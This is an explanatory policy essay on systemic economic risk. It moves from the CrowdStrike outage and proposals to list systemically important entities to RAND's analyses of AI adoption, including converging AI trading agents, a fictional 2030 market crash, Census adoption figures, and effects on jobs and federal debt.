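The outage that RAND called a "domino-effect disaster" began, by Welburn's own definitions, as a common cause failure, because the first victims had all installed the same faulty file. A rival airline with different security software could keep flying. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* describes the same danger, that one vendor's update can affect many organisations at once. The domino effect came later, when cancelled flights delayed the staff and freight of firms whose own computers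 were fine.

The RAND network model is poorly suited to finding a company like CrowdStrike. It starts from a firm's lost revenue, and CrowdStrike, which Raghavan and Schneier call mid-sized, didn't have to lose any revenue for its customers' machines to crash. Neither CrowdStrike nor Microsoft was among the top 20 firms Welburn showed in 2020. Romanosky and colleagues' approach of looking at the software organisations have installed is better suited to this.

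CISA's definition of an SIE also fits CrowdStrike poorly. Security services are part of one of the National Critical Functions, so the company could qualify as an operator. But the definition concerns the risk to that function, and much of the damage in July 2024 was to air travel and hospitals.

Welburn responded by calling on the United States to establish and codify a list of SIEs, citing CrowdStrike and Microsoft as examples. He conceded that a list might not prevent the next disruption but said it would help society plan for the effects.

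Commentators disagree about whether market concentration was to blame. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, stresses design and engineering and says regulation is no substitute for them. Just Security's *Our Lives Depend on the Cloud. Now What?* (2024) describes the update as insufficiently tested, and Raghavan and Schneier blame companies for putting expediency ahead of resilience. The Congressional Research Service, however, attributes the outage's wide reach to dependence on CrowdStrike.

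These accounts are compatible. Poor testing let a faulty update through, and it crashed so many machines because CrowdStrike had a large customer base. If CrowdStrike had tried the update on 1 per cent of its customers' machines first, it could have spared most of the others without losing any market share. Splitting the market among ten vendors would limit the damage from any one bad update but increase the number of companies that could send one.

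### Designation at CISA and in finance

Congress gave CISA $1.8 million in its 2023 budget for an office to work with SIEs, according to Federal News Network's *CISA establishing 'systemically important entities' office*. President Biden directed CISA in a 2024 memorandum to draw up a list of them. Welburn's call to write the list into law goes further, because a later president could revoke the memorandum without Congress. David Mussington, a CISA official, told Federal News Network that calling an entity systemically important does not settle what to do about it. Agencies also have to understand its vulnerabilities and what attackers are trying to do.

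CISA is now less able to do that work. In April 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another think tank, told a House subcommittee that the agency was operating at less than half its capacity. FDD blamed stalled legislation in Congress, and also criticised the Trump administration for cutting funding to key offices and closing channels for collaboration. At that capacity, CISA will struggle to keep a list of SIEs up to date, because the organisations behind each function keep changing, as the advisory committee pointed out.

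Financial regulators have been designating firms for longer, with discouraging results. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Dodd-Frank Act created, designated four nonbank firms as systemically important: AIG, GE Capital, MetLife and Prudential. By the end of 2018, none of them was still designated. MetLife won a court case against the council, and the council released the other three. GE Capital had sold most of its business by the time it was released, which could count as a success because its failure would have endangered fewer other firms. But CISA would hardly want a power company to sell off most of its operations to escape designation.

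In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to its 2019 approach (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Regulators would first try to address a risky activity wherever it occurs, and would designate a firm only if that failed. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, urged the council to adopt the proposal in its statement *Establishing Certainty in Financial Regulations*. *Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, instead proposes extending designation to technology firms, under a new council modelled on the one for finance.

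Regulating activities suits a failure like CrowdStrike's, because a rule that vendors must release security updates in stages would cover every vendor, including any that CISA had failed to list. Designation makes more sense for cloud hosting, where much of the danger comes from the number of customers on one host, even if that host is careful.

### What a list would cost

The advisory committee worried mainly about duplication. Many likely SIEs, such as banks and power companies, already answer to federal regulators for their cybersecurity, and the committee wanted CISA to defer to those regulators. It also wanted the new list to replace an older one that a 2013 executive order requires the department to keep. The experts who worked on the report included staff of JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and the power company Southern Company. Firms like these might well be on the list, so they had an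 interest in limiting the burden, but two sets of conflicting rules would not improve security.

A list could also help attackers. Auburn University (2025) advises governments to view the infrastructure they prioritise as high-risk targets. Amazon and Microsoft attract attackers anyway, so a leak would do most harm to companies whose importance few people had noticed. Keeping the list secret would protect these companies, but their customers would not learn that they needed a backup.

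The benefits depend on what CISA can offer or require. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that CISA's work with infrastructure owners relies largely on voluntary cooperation, and Auburn University notes that governments have limited authority to impose extra requirements. The Solarium Commission's proposal to give firms support in return for taking on duties would therefore need a law.

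The case for a list is strongest if CISA uses it mainly for planning, for example to decide which companies to call first in an emergency and whose backups to ask about. A wrong entry would then waste a few meetings. If designation brought heavy legal duties, a company would have good reason to contest it, as MetLife did. CISA would then have to defend the designation in court using a ranking based partly on unobserved links between firms.

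## Treating AI adoption as a systemic shock

A list of critical organisations helps a government prepare for failures in systems that the economy already depends on. In 2025 Welburn and his colleagues turned to AI, which the economy was still coming to depend on as companies in every sector decided whether and how to use it. Welburn led the first volume of RAND's Social and Economic Policy Rethink, published that September. According to RAND's *Rethinking Social and Economic Policy Systems*, the volume's seven reports address how the pace of AI adoption will affect different sectors and the country's well-being.

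### Why adoption might matter more than development

The volume's guiding claim is that how fast businesses adopt AI matters more for policy than how fast developers improve it. Welburn (2025) made this claim that April in a preliminary presentation, *AI Adoption & Systemic Shocks*. The slides include a request not to cite them, but the New York Fed has posted them online. Welburn and the RAND economist Vegard Nygaard repeated the claim in Barron's in October, in *AI Is Making Jobs, Not Taking Them*.

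A new AI model has no effect on a hospital's staffing or a bank's lending until the hospital or bank uses it. Welburn and Nygaard add that slow adoption gives workers time to adapt and policymakers time to prepare.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) traces the sharpest disagreements among economy-wide forecasts to three quantities: the share of tasks AI can do, the rate of adoption, and the investment firms make alongside it. The share of tasks AI can do depends largely on AI development. Better models also give firms a reason to adopt AI, so the rates of development and adoption are hard to separate over more than a year or two.

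The claim is weakest for harms that a few users can cause. A criminal group with a capable model can attack a payment system no matter how slowly trucking companies adopt AI.

### The AI Capabilities Framework

Adoption rates alone don't show what the adopted systems can do. Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, a report that Welburn co-wrote, use a five-level scale for this, the AI Capabilities Framework. In slightly simplified wording, the levels are:

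1. understanding language and completing basic tasks
2. stronger reasoning and problem-solving
3. working autonomously for sustained periods
4. creating and innovating
5. doing the work of a whole organisation.

In a bank, a level 1 system might answer customers' questions about their accounts. A level 3 system might manage a portfolio for weeks without supervision, and at level 5 the bank would need no human staff.

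Buenaventura and colleagues found mostly lower-level uses of AI in all four sectors they studied: health care, finance, transport, and climate and energy. Some financial systems for trading, risk management and customer service had begun to show higher-level abilities. Transport had made some progress towards sustained autonomy, and energy companies were starting to explore it. These findings cover what organisations had put to use by 2025, which was well behind what the best models could do, and that gap is a reason to watch adoption.

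The order of the upper levels isn't obvious. A system might be able to design a useful new molecule, which sounds like level 4, but not to run a laboratory unattended for a week, which sounds like level 3. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean a greater danger to the economy. If every bank used the same level 2 system to decide who gets a loan, an error in it could do far more damage than an error in a level 4 system at one bank.

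### COMPASS, applied to trading agents

RAND's *COMPASS* (2025) presents the Comprehensive Mapping Protocol for Anticipating and Adapting to Systemic Shocks, which can be used to work out how AI adoption could lead to wider damage. It is meant for analysts and senior policymakers, and also covers disruptions such as pandemics and natural disasters. RAND released it as a working paper, a format it uses to share findings before formal peer review.

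AI adoption differs from the shocks in Welburn's earlier models, which are sudden losses, because firms adopt AI gradually and expect to gain from it. COMPASS begins with a "disruptor", a broader term that can include a gradual change. Even if adoption causes no loss itself, it can change how far a later loss spreads, as the move to cloud hosting did.

One danger in Welburn's presentation is that many financial firms may all sell at once if they let AI agents trade for them and the agents' strategies become similar. The table shows the five steps for this test case.

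| Step | Applied to trading agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Disruptor | Investment firms hand trading decisions to AI agents |
| 2. Primary and secondary impacts | Trading becomes faster and cheaper, but strategies converge; a joint sell-off then weakens lenders, which cut credit to other businesses |
| 3. Affected actors | Trading firms, exchanges, savers, borrowers and regulators |
| 4. Outcomes and policy objectives | Preserve cheap access to investment while keeping markets stable |
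| 5. Policy responses | Test how agents behave together; pause trading in a crash; encourage firms to use different models |

The systemic risk arises in step 2, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 funds each sell $500 million of shares when the market has fallen by 2 per cent, and that every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by another 0.5 per cent. If only one fund follows this rule, its sale lowers prices by 0.25 per cent and the fall probably ends there. If all 20 follow it, they sell $10 billion of shares and prices fall by another 5 per cent. The total fall is then about 7 per cent, enough to trigger the selling rules of funds that had planned to hold their shares through a small dip.

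This starts as a common cause failure because of the shared rule. Falling prices then turn it into a cascade that a map of customers and suppliers would not show.

Now suppose that the 20 funds divide equally among four models with different selling rules. The same 2 per cent dip makes five funds sell $2.5 billion of shares, which lowers prices by only 1.25 per cent. The market is much safer, although adoption is just as high. For this kind of risk, the number of different models in use matters at least as much as the number of firms using them. The number of models depends partly on how many developers can produce a competitive one, so the risk depends on AI development as well as adoption.

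The policy chosen in step 5 can affect step 2. Welburn's slides raise the possibility that oversight will favour standardised AI products that comply with the rules. Each bank's supervisor might prefer a product that other supervisors had already examined, and that might be the right choice for its own bank, but many banks would then run the same product.

COMPASS's five steps help organise a discussion and bring out such conflicts, but they don't produce estimates of how likely the funds are to converge or how much credit the lenders would cut. Two careful teams could also fill in the table differently.

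### The crash of 2030

Welburn's April 2025 presentation also includes a fictional account of such a crisis. By 2030, AI agents carry out 92 per cent of trades, trading costs have fallen by 64 per cent, and markets have been unusually calm for 18 months. In March, a cyberattack on a wholesale payments system delays payments and sets off rumours. The agents' strategies turn out to be alike, buyers disappear and the trouble spreads from one kind of asset to another. The S&P 500 share index drops by 18.7 per cent, its worst fall since 1987, even though exchanges halt trading.

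The comparison with 1987 makes sense only if the fall happens in a single day, since share prices fell further over several weeks in 2020. Under current US rules, a one-day fall of that size would trigger the market-wide trading pauses at 7 and 13 per cent, but would be just short of the 20 per cent threshold that closes the market until the next morning.

The scenario shows one way a crash could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Its precise figures make the story vivid, but they aren't forecasts. The crisis starts with a cyberattack, which AI makes worse. In a market with more varied strategies, the same attack might have caused only a brief disruption.

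In *AI and Systemic Risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) similarly describe AI as a source of several risks that often amplify existing hazards. Three of the paper's four authors hold positions at the European Systemic Risk Board, and the 2030 scenario would easily pass that body's test for a systemic cyber incident, because the damage spreads through financial losses. The scenario is about a financial crash, although Welburn had for years urged people to look beyond finance. An equally detailed scenario about hospitals or freight would have better demonstrated the wider definition.

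### How quickly businesses are adopting AI

In Barron's, Welburn and Nygaard used recent US Census Bureau surveys to argue that AI adoption was slow and uneven. About 2 per cent of businesses in transport and warehousing used AI, compared with roughly 10 per cent in finance and insurance and 25 per cent in information technology. They described these figures as use of generative AI, which produces text or images, although the Census Bureau had asked about AI in general.

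The newer figures are much higher. On 3 May 2026 the rate was 19.8 per cent for all businesses, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and 39.7 per cent in the information sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, so the jump in its figures for finance does not show that adoption more than tripled in a few months. The bureau previously asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about use in any business function. An insurer whose staff use a chatbot to draft marketing emails could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

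The Economic Innovation Group compared September answers to the old question with November answers to the new one and found large gaps in some industries. Two months is a short time for so many firms to have changed how they work, and adoption rates in finance and information then did not change significantly between December and May. Both facts suggest that much of the apparent jump came from the new wording.

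On the new measure, the overall rate stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to May. The growth came from firms with at least 20 employees, while use among smaller firms didn't change significantly. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that by August, rates ranged from about a fifth among the smallest firms to more than a third among the largest. Retail lagged at around 14 per cent in May.

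So "uneven" has held up well. "Slow" has held up over these months too, but that judgment depends on what one expected. Welburn and Nygaard were comparing adoption with the hype from Silicon Valley and Wall Street, which gives no figure to measure against. Businesses' own plans are a better standard, and firms have roughly kept to them. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9 per cent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate matched that by the end of June. More than 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the actual rate in May was close to that.

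Other surveys suggest much wider adoption. In the San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. A survey of senior business leaders that month implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

Part of the difference comes from counting people instead of firms. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each don't, only 10 per cent of the firms have adopted it, but 91 per cent of the workers are at a firm that has. This can't explain the whole gap, however. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a special set of Census questions on AI and found that 18 per cent of firms used it, rising to only 32 per cent when they weighted firms by employment. The San Francisco Fed also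 points to differences in how the surveys choose and question people, and says some respondents may overstate their use of AI to look up to date.

Counts of firms are a particularly poor guide in the trading example. A two-person insurance agency and a giant investment bank each count as one business in the main Census rate. If 10 per cent of financial firms use AI, those firms could account for very little trading or nearly all of it. A regulator would also need to know which models firms use, and for what, to judge whether they might sell at the same time.

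### Whether AI is adding or cutting jobs

Lenny Mendonca and Martin Neil Baily (2026) argue that AI's threat to jobs deserves more attention than its threat to the financial system. They understand why people worry about finance, because memories of 2008 still shape discussions of economic risk, a point Welburn also made in 2020.

Welburn and Nygaard were less worried about jobs. Using Census data, they reported that AI had led some businesses to cut employment but a larger share to increase it. They thought many predictions of mass unemployment came from confusing exposure with replacement. They cited an OpenAI estimate that 19 per cent of workers could have at least half their tasks exposed to automation by language models. If a model can draft a worker's reports, the worker may still have to find out what the client wants and take responsibility for the result.

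Total employment can fall even when more firms report job gains than losses. If six firms each add two workers and three firms each cut ten, there are 18 fewer jobs overall. A firm that uses AI well may also take customers from a rival that doesn't use it. If the rival then lays people off, it wouldn't report those cuts as AI-related.

The Census data for 2026 support the claim in the Barron's article that AI-related job cuts were rare. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of firms with such cuts at 2 per cent. Two-thirds of firms using AI reported using it solely to help with tasks, and most of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a few. The study's headline figures don't include the share of firms that added jobs, so they can't confirm the article's claim that gains were more common than losses. About 117,000 businesses answered during the survey period, but nine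 in ten of those asked didn't respond.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the analysis accounted for those two factors. The correlation doesn't prove that deeper use caused the cuts, and firms with broader use also tended to perform better commercially. But 57 per cent of firms using AI still used it in three functions or fewer. If the pattern holds, the calm during early adoption may be a poor guide to what happens when firms reorganise their work around AI.

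Welburn and Nygaard found that a substantial share of businesses planned to replace human tasks with AI. They said the effect on jobs would depend on how many tasks AI could eventually do and how many new ones it created. Many others have since become more worried. Wong (2026) reported in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’* that more than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders warned in July 2026 of the possible economic effects of AI, including large-scale job displacement.

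Job losses can also become a systemic risk in Welburn's sense, because the damage can spread through lower spending and tax revenue, as it did in the pandemic. Widespread replacement of workers by AI could cause such damage without a stock market crash, though higher output from AI would offset some of the loss. Slower adoption would give people more time to find other work.

### Growth and the federal debt

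Welburn, Garber and colleagues (2025) provide a visual summary of the RAND volume in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands*. The accompanying overview, RAND's *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (2025), reports potential gains for productivity growth and the federal debt but "limited visibility" into the effects on jobs. It does not quantify either gain.

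The size of the gain matters because small differences in growth accumulate. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, the economy is about 1 per cent larger after a decade, compared with about 10 per cent if it adds a full point. For a government whose debt equals a year's GDP, that 10 per cent gain would reduce the debt to about 91 per cent of GDP without any repayment, and higher incomes would also bring in more tax.

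In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) analyse long-term scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with different amounts of job displacement and inequality. In the mildest scenario, AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion, as they explain in *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* (World Commerce Review). In the most severe, displaced workers never return to work and income shifts almost entirely to the owners of capital. Even then, federal debt would be around 126 per cent of GDP, 49 percentage points lower than in the baseline, according to Columbia Gorge News.

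That looks like surprisingly good news from a social disaster, but it depends on the government doing nothing to help. Elmendorf told Columbia Gorge News that he neither expected nor recommended such inaction. He also said his own forecast would include a larger boost from AI than the 0.1 percentage points the Congressional Budget Office assumes.

Economists at the Yale Budget Lab included some government support for people who lose their jobs in their scenarios of AI's effect on the budget. They based their assumptions on a survey of economists and technologists, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). With strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, the national debt levelled off as a share of the economy. When many people lost their jobs and the government supported those who couldn't find work, AI still improved the budget,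 but by less.

RAND has since studied worse outcomes too, in work that Welburn did not co-author. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) include two scenarios in which displaced workers don't find new jobs. They suggest that a universal income or similar payments could keep people spending, but warn that these would need a robust source of funding. If a few firms made very large profits by replacing workers, the government could consider special taxes, regulation or even nationalisation.
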